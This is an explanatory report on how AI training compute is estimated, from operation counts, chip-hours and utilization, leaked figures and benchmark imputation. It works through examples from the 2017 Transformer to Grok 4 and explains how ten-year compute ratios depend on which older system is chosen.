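| 12 feed-forward blocks | 2.0e8 | 2.0e8 |
| Output layer | 6.1e7 | 6.1e7 |
| Forward pass | 3.1e8 | 4.1e8 |
| Whole training run | 7.0e18 | 9.3e18 |

Epoch AI checks its example by adding up the parameters in the same way, and gets 210 million, close to the 213 million that Vaswani and colleagues report. But the match seems to come from two errors that cancel out. Epoch AI undercounts the parameters in the attention blocks, and it counts three vocabulary tables, although Vaswani and colleagues used one shared table. Correcting both errors, with 1,024 inputs per head and one table of 37,000 tokens, gives 214 million.

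The 6ND shortcut gives 9.6e18 FLOP, close to the corrected count, when D is based on 25,000 tokens per batch. Each batch held about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. Using all 50,000 would overstate the compute by about a factor of two, because the source tokens pass only through the encoder and the target tokens only through the decoder.

Vaswani and colleagues published a third figure, 2.3e19 FLOP. They multiplied eight Nvidia P100 chips by 3.5 days and by 9.5e12 FLOP/s, their estimate of the speed each chip could sustain. If the corrected count is right, the chips averaged only 41% of that speed, so the published figure is more than double the compute actually used. The 9.5e12 FLOP/s is probably close to the chip's top speed.

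Llama 3.1 405B used 5.4 million times as much compute as the 2017 Transformer by Epoch AI's count, 4.1 million times as much by the corrected count, and 1.7 million times as much by Vaswani and colleagues' own figure.

### Estimating from chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum in FLOP/s, and utilization is the share of it that the training run achieves. Papers often combine the number of chips and the training time into a single figure, in chip-days or GPU-hours.

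Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI said that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip over 2,500 days. The V100's peak is 125e12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125e12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1e21 FLOP

OpenAI published the chip-days and the type of chip, but not the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits because a large company training an expensive model in 2020 had good reason to use the faster format. For work before 2019, it normally assumes 32 bits. The V100 reaches its peak speed only if the sizes of the network's layers suit its specialised circuits, so Epoch AI assumed 30% of peak speed, the bottom of its usual range of 30 to 40%. At 40%, the estimate would be 1.1e22.

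### How much of their peak speed chips achieve

Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. Some of it comes from memory, whose speed has improved more slowly than that of the chips' arithmetic. When thousands of chips train one model, they also wait for each other's results.

The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines as the tokens processed per second, times the FLOP each token requires, divided by the chips' peak speed. It excludes recomputation and differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays, which can stay high while a chip waits for data.

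Epoch AI's 2022 guide recommended assuming 30% utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks. Its current documentation gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs. The 2022 guide drew on a few published figures, other researchers' estimates, and Hobbhahn's tests of training image networks on a single chip. The table adds two more recent models.

| Training run | Utilization | Basis |
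|---|---|---|
| Image networks on one P100 | 30–75% | Hobbhahn's tests |
| Systems in OpenAI's 2018 survey | 33% | Assumption |
| GPT-3 | 25% | Published figure |
| GShard, a Google translation model | 39% | Published figure |
| Large language models in Narayanan and colleagues' tests | 43–52% | Developers' figure |
| LaMDA, a Google language model | 56.5% | Developers' figure |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38–43% | Developers' figure |
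| Beam | 18–21% | Developers' figure |

The utilization recommended for language models was cautious, since several developers had already exceeded it. One reason to assume low utilization is that a large model has to be spread over many chips. Another is that Narayanan and colleagues were trying to maximise utilization, and most developers probably put in less effort.

Beam's utilization was well below Epoch AI's current range of 30 to 50%. It was 21% when training ran steadily, 18% including the slow periods after restarts, and 13.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. An estimator who knew only the chips and the training time, and assumed 40%, would overstate Beam's compute by a factor of about two. Beam trained on Nvidia's B300, whose peak of 2,250e12 FLOP/s is more than twice that of the H100 used for Llama 3.1. Faster chips may be harder to use fully, though a single model can't establish that.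 Denain and Wu also assumed only 15 to 35% for the Chinese companies' pre-training, so Epoch AI's range may be too high for some recent models.

Developers calculate these percentages rather than measuring them directly. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) warns that FLOP/s figures are always estimates, with "widely different practices across papers". Hobbhahn tried several profilers, which are programs meant to record the operations a chip performs, but most could not handle the backward pass. Only Nvidia's could, and it missed some operations and counted one operation 16 times. For two network designs it implied a utilization of about 4%, which he attributed to miscounting.

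### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to test the hardware method against the count. Meta's model card, a summary published with the model, gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. Nvidia puts the H100's peak at 989e12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed:

30.84e6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.1e26 FLOP

The 6ND estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP is 35% of what the chips could have performed at peak speed during training, but Meta reports a higher utilization of 38 to 43%, with 41% for the main setup of 16,384 chips. At 41%, the hardware method gives 4.5e25 FLOP, almost a fifth more than the 6ND estimate.

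Two details account for most of the gap. Meta's utilization figure describes the chips while training was running, but the run stopped at least once a day for maintenance or because of failures. Over one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. Meta says over 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. If the model card's hours include the stoppages and exactly 90% of the time was useful, the implied utilization while running rises from 35% to 38%.

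The comparison also depends on whether attention is counted. Meta cites the definition of utilization from Google's PaLM model, which counts attention in full. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reproduces the formula. Adding Nvidia's 9% for attention brings the implied utilization to about 42%, close to the 41% that Meta reports. The final stage with longer texts would raise it slightly further, but the two methods agree to within about 10%.

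The check is limited because Meta's utilization figure depends on an assumed number of FLOP per token. If that number were wrong, both results would be wrong by the same factor. The comparison does confirm that the token count, chip-hours and utilization are consistent with each other.

Without Meta's utilization figure, an estimator would have had to use Epoch AI's range of 30 to 50%, which gives between 3.3e25 and 5.5e25 FLOP. That range includes the right answer, but its top is 1.7 times its bottom.

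### Common errors and their size

Wrong inputs can do more damage than the approximations in either method.

| Error | Effect on the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using total instead of active parameters | Too high by total ÷ active | 20 times, if 5% of the parameters are active |
| Forgetting repeat passes over the data | Too low by the number of passes | 90 times for AlexNet |
| Using the wrong number format | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 4 | 4 times for MedBERT |
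| Using the sparse peak speed | 2 times too high | Nvidia's A100 and later chips |
| Counting a multiply-add as one operation | 2 times too low | Output of some counting software |
| Using chip-hours for a whole family of models | Depends on the family | 1.3 times too high for Llama 3.1 405B |

Repeat passes over the data are easy to miss in language models because developers tend to state the size of the dataset. Kaplan and colleagues describe a dataset of 23 billion tokens, but their standard run made 250,000 updates, each using 512 texts of 1,024 tokens. That is 131 billion tokens in all, so the run went through the data nearly six times.

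Recent Nvidia chips can run twice as fast if half of the parameters are zero in a regular pattern, because they skip the multiplications by zero. Nvidia lists this doubled speed, the "sparse" peak, on the A100's data sheet with an asterisk. According to Epoch AI, the sparse peak is relevant only for inference, so estimates of training compute should use the lower, "dense" figure.

Data sheets list a separate speed for each number format. The H100's peak is 989e12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979e12 with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's example of an ambiguous case is MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers reported neither the number format nor whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, so the compute estimate could be off by a factor of four.

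Hobbhahn found that three common counting programs treat a multiply-add as one operation instead of two. Utilization calculated from their output is half the true value unless the estimator doubles the count.

A published chip-hour total can cover more than one model. Meta's model card gives 39.3 million hours for Llama 3.1, but this includes the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters as well as the largest one.

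These errors multiply when they occur together. An estimator who uses the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run, and the sparse figure instead of the dense one, gets a result four times too high.

### Which method to prefer

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the inputs, because the hardware method usually needs a guess at utilization. For a standard language model, the number of parameters and tokens gives the compute to within 10 or 15%, regardless of which chips the developer used or how efficiently they ran. A guess at utilization can easily be off by more than that, and by a factor of two in a case like Beam.

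Counting covers only the operations the estimator thinks of. The count for AlphaGo Zero was 500 times too low because it left out the games the program played against itself. The hardware method would have included them, but only if DeepMind had reported all the machines that played the games, not just the 64 GPUs that performed the updates. Chip-hours are also the better starting point when a network's design is unusual or poorly described.

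Epoch AI recommends using both methods where possible. When it did so for several models in 2022, the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. A much larger gap would be a reason to check for a missing part of the training or a wrong input. Even when utilization is assumed, Epoch AI expects an estimate to be within a factor of three of the truth if the other details are known.

The method used for each system in a ten-year ratio often depends on what its developers published. Older papers tend to describe the network in full and say little about the hardware, so estimators usually count the older system's operations. For a recent system whose size is secret, they may know only the chips and the training time, so the ratio depends directly on the utilization they assume. If they assume 40% and the chips achieved 20%, the ratio will be twice as high as it should be.

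## Estimating compute when the developer discloses little

The companies behind the best-known models rarely publish the size of their networks or the chips they trained on, so an outsider can seldom apply either method directly. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 1e25 FLOP to train, with the basis for each estimate. It took the figure directly from the developer's announcement for only one of the 33 models, Inflection AI's Inflection-2. For another seven, it multiplied a parameter count by a dataset size, although Meta had also published a total for one of them, Llama 3.1 405B. None of the 21 models on the list from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI is among those eight.

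Some of the eight involve guesses too. For Doubao-pro, a ByteDance language model, Epoch AI calculated training compute from 500 billion parameters and 8.35 trillion tokens. *Compute-intensive models*, an annotated early-2025 copy of Epoch AI's entries, marks both numbers as speculative. The list gives the same total of 2.5e25 FLOP but rates it "High-precision".

A developer that published these details would show its rivals how it built the model and roughly what it paid. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", but declined to give an exact number.

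Estimators therefore rely on other evidence. The strongest is usually an executive's statement about the cluster, because the executive knows the real figure, even if the statement is vague or boastful. Leaked figures can be more detailed, but nobody at the company has confirmed them. Benchmark scores allow only an indirect estimate, made by comparing the model with others. A company's budget and power supply limit how much compute it could have used, but they don't show how it divided its chips among projects. Extrapolating from a trend is the weakest method because it uses no information about the model itself.

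### GPT-4 from leaked figures

The usual figure for GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP, comes from a leak. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The A100's peak is 312e12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Over 95 days at full speed, the chips would have performed:

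25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 312e12 ≈ 6.4e25 FLOP

Epoch AI's figure is 33% of that. The implied utilization is 35% if the run took 90 days and 31% if it took 100. Both are plausible because they fall within the range Epoch AI considers typical for large training runs.

The GPT-4 entry in *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. With the reported chip count and training time, the low end would require 13% utilization and the high end 69%. Few large runs come near either value, so the interval must also allow for errors in the chip count or training time. Epoch AI labels the estimate "Speculative" because it relies on second-hand reporting. That category covers figures that could be wrong by a factor of 31, so the interval is more informative than the label for GPT-4.

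The same entry mentions a second-hand report that GPT-4 processed 13 trillion tokens. Dividing the compute estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP by six times that number gives about 270 billion active parameters. This isn't a useful check on the estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published a parameter count to compare it with and the entry also credits the token count to SemiAnalysis. An error by SemiAnalysis could therefore affect both the token count and the compute estimate.

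Several other estimates depend on the one for GPT-4. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which Epoch AI converts to 8.4e24 FLOP. xAI said Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4. Epoch AI's figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 assume that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a similar scale to GPT-4. If OpenAI used far fewer chips than the leak suggests, all of these figures are probably too high, and averaging them would not remove the error.

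### Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI's statements

xAI has said more about its hardware than most of its competitors. It trained Grok 3 on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis with about 100,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as writing that pre-training had finished "with 10X more compute than Grok 2". Epoch AI's early-2025 entry cites a different statement from xAI, which put the multiple at around 15. From that and the training time on 100,000 H100s, Epoch AI arrived at 4.64e26 FLOP. Its main table now gives 3.5e26.

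Estimating Grok 3's compute as 10 or 15 times Grok 2's is partly circular, because Epoch AI derived its Grok 2 figure partly from xAI's comparison of the two models. Epoch AI put Grok 2 at 2.96e25 FLOP, so the two multiples would put Grok 3 at 3.0e26 and 4.4e26 FLOP.

The size of the cluster is better evidence. At 40% utilization, it would perform:

100,000 × 86,400 × 989e12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.4e24 FLOP a day

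Reaching 3.5e26 FLOP would take 102 days and reaching 4.64e26 would take 136, so Epoch AI's two figures differ by about a month of training. A difference in utilization could equally explain the gap, because 3.5e26 FLOP takes 82 days at 50% utilization and 137 days at 30%. The number of chips is fairly certain, so the estimate depends largely on the number of days and the utilization. Musk's statement covers only pre-training, so any later RL would add to the total.

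The estimate of 5.0e26 FLOP for Grok 4 rests on more assumptions. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up, and estimated that the model took 246 million H100-hours. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Epoch AI also derived a cost of $490 million and an electricity use of 310 gigawatt-hours from the chip-hours, so neither figure is an independent check on the compute.

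The figures for H100-hours and FLOP don't fit together well. At full 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would supply 8.8e26 FLOP, so using 5.0e26 implies 57% utilization. That is slightly above the 56.5% that Google reported for LaMDA and well above Epoch AI's usual range of 30 to 50%. Reinforcement learning makes 57% even less likely, because chips generally run less efficiently while a model generates its attempts. Either the hours are too low, the FLOP figure is too high, or xAI did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

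At 40% utilization, 246 million hours would give 3.5e26 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3. This may be a coincidence, or the hours may describe Grok 3's run or only Grok 4's pre-training. A slide that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch apparently gave the two models equal pre-training compute, in which case RL would account for the whole increase of 1.5e26 FLOP from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

If RL took as many chip-hours as pre-training, but at a third of the utilization, it would add about 1.2e26 FLOP, for a total of 4.7e26. At a fifth of the utilization, the total would be 4.2e26. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.0e26 is a little higher than both, but the gap is small compared with the other uncertainties in a ten-year ratio.

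### Reading compute off benchmark scores

For some closed models, nobody outside the company knows which chips were used or how long training took. Epoch AI then infers compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, a method it calls imputation. Benchmarks are standard tests such as MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

Epoch AI first collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute it knows, such as Llama 3, and for the models it wants to estimate. For each benchmark, it then fits a curve relating score to compute. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that starts near the bottom score, rises steeply and levels off near the top. In its simplest form, for a score s between 0 and 1 and compute C:

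s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m)))

The fit determines two numbers. The first, m, is the order of magnitude at which models score 50%, and k is the steepness of the rise. To estimate an unknown model, Epoch AI runs the curve backwards from its score:

log₁₀C = m + ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ k

It repeats this for every benchmark on which the model has a score and takes the median of the results.

The method is less precise near the top of a benchmark's scale, as an invented benchmark with m = 24 and k = 2 shows. A score of 50% corresponds to 1.0e24 FLOP and a score of 52% to 1.1e24, so two extra points raise the estimate by a tenth. A score of 95% corresponds to 3.0e25 FLOP and a score of 97% to 5.5e25, so two extra points nearly double the estimate. A few badly worded questions could account for a two-point difference. The best models score near the top of many older benchmarks, so their compute is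 the hardest to estimate with this method.

Epoch AI tests the method on models whose compute is known. It leaves one model out, fits the curves to the rest, and compares the estimate for the omitted model with the known value. In one test, it left out the whole Llama 3 family and estimated compute for three of its models.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
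| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, small | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, medium | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, large | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 times too high |

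The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0, which is respectable for a method that uses no information about the training. But there are only seven estimates, from five tests, and all the tests use models whose developers disclosed enough for a direct estimate. The largest of these models took 3.8e25 FLOP to train, so the tests don't show how well the method works on larger ones.

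The worst error was an overestimate for DeepSeek-V2, which performed as well as models trained with several times its compute. The curves will overestimate compute for any model trained with better algorithms or data than the comparison models. To limit this bias, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also chose not to use them to estimate compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the comparison models and had probably benefited from newer methods. It excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because they score higher partly by doing more computation when answering.

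Video generators have few standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI can only compare their quality. It lists OpenAI's Sora as above 1e25 FLOP because users preferred its videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, and because OpenAI had more chips. The same list describes Movie Gen as slightly under 1e25 FLOP, but Epoch AI's main table gives 1.6e24 for Movie Gen's video model, about a sixth of 1e25. A model could therefore produce better videos than Movie Gen and still have used well under 1e25 FLOP.

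### Why imputed figures can't be reused

Imputation assumes that a given score requires a given amount of compute, so researchers can't use the imputed figures as evidence of how closely capability follows compute. If they plotted GPT-4o's scores against its imputed 3.8e25 FLOP, the point would fall close to the curve because Epoch AI used that curve to estimate the compute. Adding ten such models would make the relationship look tighter without adding any information about it. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of such analyses, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

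The problem also affects growth rates. If a company learned to reach the same scores with a third of the compute, imputation would give three times the true figure, and an improvement in algorithms would look like growth in compute. Seven of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have purely imputed figures, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and models of this kind determine a frontier trend for 2024.

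### Budgets and power supply

Dividing a training budget by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware method converts to compute. If "a few $10M's" means $30 million, an H100 costs $2 an hour and utilization is 40%, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 2.1e25 FLOP. But $20 million at $3 an hour and 30% utilization gives 7.1e24 FLOP, and $80 million at $1.50 an hour and 50% utilization gives 9.5e25, so the estimates span a thirteenfold range. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic described in similar terms, Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP.

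Total company spending is an even less precise guide. Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and less than a tenth of that money went into final training runs. The estimates for some of those runs are little more than guesses. Epoch AI puts Sora Turbo between 1e24 and 1e26 FLOP, and each of the first o-series reasoning models between 1 and 30% of its base model's compute.

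Power supply is useful for estimating compute because companies find it difficult to hide. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in terms of power, and had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power per H100-equivalent fell from about 1,900 watts to 1,100 over those two years because newer chips performed more computation per watt. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 power supply would give about 980,000 H100-equivalents, which is too low by a factor of 1.7.

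Even an accurate count of a company's chips is a poor guide to the compute used in any one training run, because the largest run the company could physically do is well above what it would sensibly choose to do. Josh You, an Epoch AI researcher, told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs. He thought at the time that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total, which it also needed for experiments and for serving customers. He said that tying up half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

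### How far the estimates have moved

Epoch AI's revisions give some idea of the real errors. Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP describes the state of the field in mid-2025, and its main table runs to September 2025. The two have 22 models with figures in common, and 16 of the figures agree to two digits. That isn't confirmation, because Epoch AI may simply not have revisited them. The largest changes are:

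| Model | List of models above 1e25 FLOP | Main table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | 2.1e26 | 3.3 times higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 | 2.7e25 | 1.3 times lower |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 3.5e26 | 1.3 times lower |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0e25 | 8.0e24 | 1.3 times lower |

Neither the list nor the table gives dates or reasons for these changes. The figure for Grok 3 must have changed after early 2025, when Epoch AI still listed it as 4.64e26. Epoch AI may have given more weight to Musk's tenfold multiple, since 3.5e26 lies between 10 and 15 times the estimate for Grok 2.

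The revision to GPT-4.5's estimate probably reflects a change of method. The figure of 6.4e25 FLOP came from benchmark scores, whereas Epoch AI used hardware and training time in its estimate of OpenAI's spending. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. At 35% utilization, the low ends of both ranges give 1.1e26 FLOP, the high ends 4.9e26 and the geometric midpoints 2.3e26.

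The main table's 2.1e26 is close to that midpoint. It is also exactly ten times GPT-4's figure, and Epoch AI may have derived it that way. OpenAI historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), so half a generation would mean a tenfold increase.

Either way, the higher figure is more credible. To have used only 6.4e25 FLOP, OpenAI would have needed the smallest cluster, the shortest run and a utilization of about 21%. That imputed figure also came from extrapolating the curves far beyond Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Epoch AI's tests. The mid-2025 list also calls GPT-4.5 a "next-generation" model alongside Grok 3, but lists Grok 3 with seven times as much compute.

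The hardware estimate is also uncertain. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute GPT-4.5 needed "was not available as part of one cluster". If OpenAI linked the Arizona site to others, satellite images of Arizona alone would miss some of the chips. But Tootoonchian may have been counting separate buildings on one campus as separate clusters, in which case his remark wouldn't affect the estimate.

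An error of a factor of 3.3 is larger than the average in Epoch AI's tests but within their 90% interval. A ten-year ratio calculated in mid-2025 with GPT-4.5 as the new system would have been less than a third of the ratio calculated with the current figure.

### What is public about 2026 models

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, its model database was last updated on 24 November 2026 and contains over 3,700 models, but the list of models above 1e25 FLOP includes none from 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, then over a year old, as the largest known training run. Developers have probably trained larger models since, but outsiders can only place bounds on their size.

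One limit comes from the biggest data centre. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. If its owner had used the whole site for one run of 100 days at 35% utilization, the run would have taken:

1.5e6 × 100 × 86,400 × 989e12 × 0.35 ≈ 4.5e27 FLOP

That is about nine times Grok 4's compute. The developer of a model released earlier in 2026 would have had less hardware, because training must have started months before release. Lee (December 2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days, or 1.5e27 FLOP in total. Epoch AI's September summary gives 700,000 H100-equivalents for the largest site then known, which would supply 2.1e27 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilization.

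A developer's spending also limits how much compute a training run could have used. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, that would buy 6.2e27 FLOP if all of it went into one run. At the three companies where Epoch AI compared final training runs with research spending, the final runs took only 10 to 23% of the R&D budget. The same shares of Anthropic's spending would buy 6e26 to 1.4e27 FLOP a quarter. This range is probably too high, because the $10 billion also covers the cost of serving customers.

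Extrapolation gives a similar range but has much less justification. If training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year from Grok 4 in July 2025, it reaches 3.6e27 to 4.9e27 FLOP by December 2026. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives 3.8e27 to 8.8e27 FLOP, so the estimate depends on the starting model as well as the growth rate.

| Basis | Assumptions | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta, December 2025 | 70 runs the size of GPT-4's | 1.5e27 |
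| Largest site in the September 2026 summary | 700,000 H100-equivalents, 100 days, 35% | 2.1e27 |
| Colossus 2, at Beam's utilization | 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 100 days, 20% | 2.6e27 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 100 days, 35% | 4.5e27 |
| Anthropic's spending, third quarter of 2026 | All on one run, $2 an hour, 35% | 6.2e27 |
| Trend from Grok 4 | 4 to 5 times a year | 3.6e27 to 4.9e27 |
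| Trend from GPT-4 | 4 to 5 times a year | 3.8e27 to 8.8e27 |

Extrapolating the trend from Grok 4 gives an amount of compute that matches the capacity of Colossus 2, so one site could supply it. This doesn't show that anybody carried out such a run. A developer can also exceed the single-site figures by linking several sites, training for longer than 100 days or using 8-bit arithmetic.

Past extrapolations have predicted the compute of the largest models reasonably well, but the timing less well. In 2024, Epoch AI expected that growth of four times a year would take the top models past 1e26 FLOP before the year ended, but the first released model above that level was Grok 3, in February 2025. Starting from the 5.0e25 FLOP of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in the main table, the same growth rate would have reached 1e26 by June 2024 and 2.6e26 by the time xAI released Grok 3.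 The actual figure was 3.5e26. The record did not change for over a year and then rose sevenfold with one model, so a smooth trend can be accurate over several years and badly wrong in a particular month.

A later projection is harder to judge. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but its published figures include only four: GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have trained many such models without disclosing enough for an estimate.

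None of these calculations sets a minimum. A new flagship can use less compute than its predecessor, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. A 2026 model could have used anywhere from less than Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to nearly ten times that amount. Grok 4 is still the most recent record-holder with a published estimate, so a ten-year ratio should compare it with a system from around July 2015.

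## Choosing the older system and calculating the ratio

The ten-year ratio is the newer system's training compute divided by the older system's, so it depends heavily on which older system is chosen. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and the system in Epoch AI's table released closest to ten years earlier is DCNN, an image network from the University of Maryland that took 4.8e17 FLOP to train. Grok 4 used about a billion times as much compute as DCNN, but only 1.7 million times as much as SNM-skip, a Google language model from December 2014 that was the largest system in the table when DCNN came out.

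### What each choice measures

Dividing by the compute of the largest system at the earlier date shows how much the largest training run has grown. This suits Grok 4, which has the largest published estimate of any current system, because both systems are then the largest of their time. SNM-skip held the record until October 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Fan reached 3.8e20 FLOP. The method's weakness is that the result depends on a single old estimate, often for a system that few people have studied closely.

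A famous system is easier to explain to readers and usually better documented. But it may not be the system that used the most compute, because systems become famous for their results. VGG16, an image-recognition network from the University of Oxford, is much better known than SNM-skip, which came out three months later and used 25 times as much compute.

Comparing systems from the same field shows how much that field has scaled up. The largest system that Epoch AI lists under vision alone, Google's ViT-22B of February 2023, used 1.9e23 FLOP, about 320,000 times as much as the largest vision network of ten years earlier. GPT-4, released a month later, used 8.1 million times as much compute as the largest language model of early 2013, so the language ratio was 25 times the vision ratio over almost the same decade. Grok 4 handles text, images and speech, but language is its main field, so a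 language model is the natural comparison.

Averaging several systems shows how the leading group has changed and reduces the effect of a single bad estimate. The average should be a geometric mean, which averages the exponents, because in an ordinary mean of the five largest systems from the year to July 2015, SNM-skip alone would supply three quarters of the total. The geometric mean of those five systems is 3.5e19 FLOP. For the five largest systems from the year to July 2025 it is 1.5e26, so the ratio is 4.2 million. Dividing Grok 4's compute by the older average would give 14 million, but that would compare the largest recent system with a typical leading system from ten years earlier.

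The choice of five is arbitrary too. Two of the five older systems are versions of the same VGG network, and counting them as one raises the ratio from 4.2 million to 6.2 million.

### The ratios for Grok 4

The table below shows Grok 4's compute, 5.0e26 FLOP, divided by that of each of five older systems. Seq2Seq is a Google translation network. The last column adjusts each ratio to a gap of exactly ten years, assuming compute grew at a constant rate between the two releases.

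| Older system | Released | FLOP | Years before Grok 4 | Ratio | Growth per year | Scaled to ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | September 2014 | 1.2e19 | 10.8 | 42 million | 5.1 times | 11 million |
| Seq2Seq | September 2014 | 5.6e19 | 10.8 | 9 million | 4.4 times | 2.6 million |
| SNM-skip | December 2014 | 3.0e20 | 10.6 | 1.7 million | 3.9 times | 740,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | 1.9e21 | 9.4 | 260,000 | 3.7 times | 540,000 |
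| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6e21 | 8.8 | 76,000 | 3.6 times | 360,000 |

AlphaGo Lee and GNMT came out less than ten years before Grok 4, so their ratios are too low to serve as ten-year figures. Starting from GNMT instead of SNM-skip, which came out less than two years earlier, cuts the ratio by a factor of 22. Most of that difference is ordinary growth, since training compute growing four- to fivefold a year would rise 12- to 19-fold between those two dates.

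Scaling the ratios to ten years narrows the spread between the highest and lowest from 550-fold to 30-fold. The remaining spread arises because VGG16 used far less compute than the largest runs of its time, while GNMT was well above the trend. For SNM-skip, both the scaled ratio of 740,000 and the unscaled ratio of 1.7 million are defensible. Scaling lowers the ratio because SNM-skip came out 10.6 years before Grok 4, but it still held the compute record in July 2015, so the unscaled figure is the ratio between the records of July 2025 and July 2015.

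AlexNet is the usual starting point for the decade from 2012 to 2022. The largest system of 2022 was Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with further training on mathematics, at 2.7e24 FLOP. That is 5.7 million times AlexNet's 4.7e17. AlexNet wasn't quite the largest system of 2012, but using the largest instead makes little difference. A Google vision network from July of that year took 6.0e17 FLOP, which lowers the ratio to 4.5 million.

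The ratio between records also jumps around from year to year, because each record can stand for months and then rise steeply.

| Date | Largest system | Largest system ten years earlier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Minerva | Google's 2012 vision network | 4.5 million |
| End of 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | DistBelief NNLM, a Google language model | 19 million |
| End of 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | SNM-skip | 170,000 |
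| July 2025 | Grok 4 | SNM-skip | 1.7 million |
| October 2026 | Grok 4 | GNMT | 76,000 |

Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the ratio fell by a factor of 115 because the older record had risen from 2.6e18 to 3.0e20 FLOP during 2014. The newer system was the same in both ratios. A reader comparing them could easily conclude that AI training had declined sharply.

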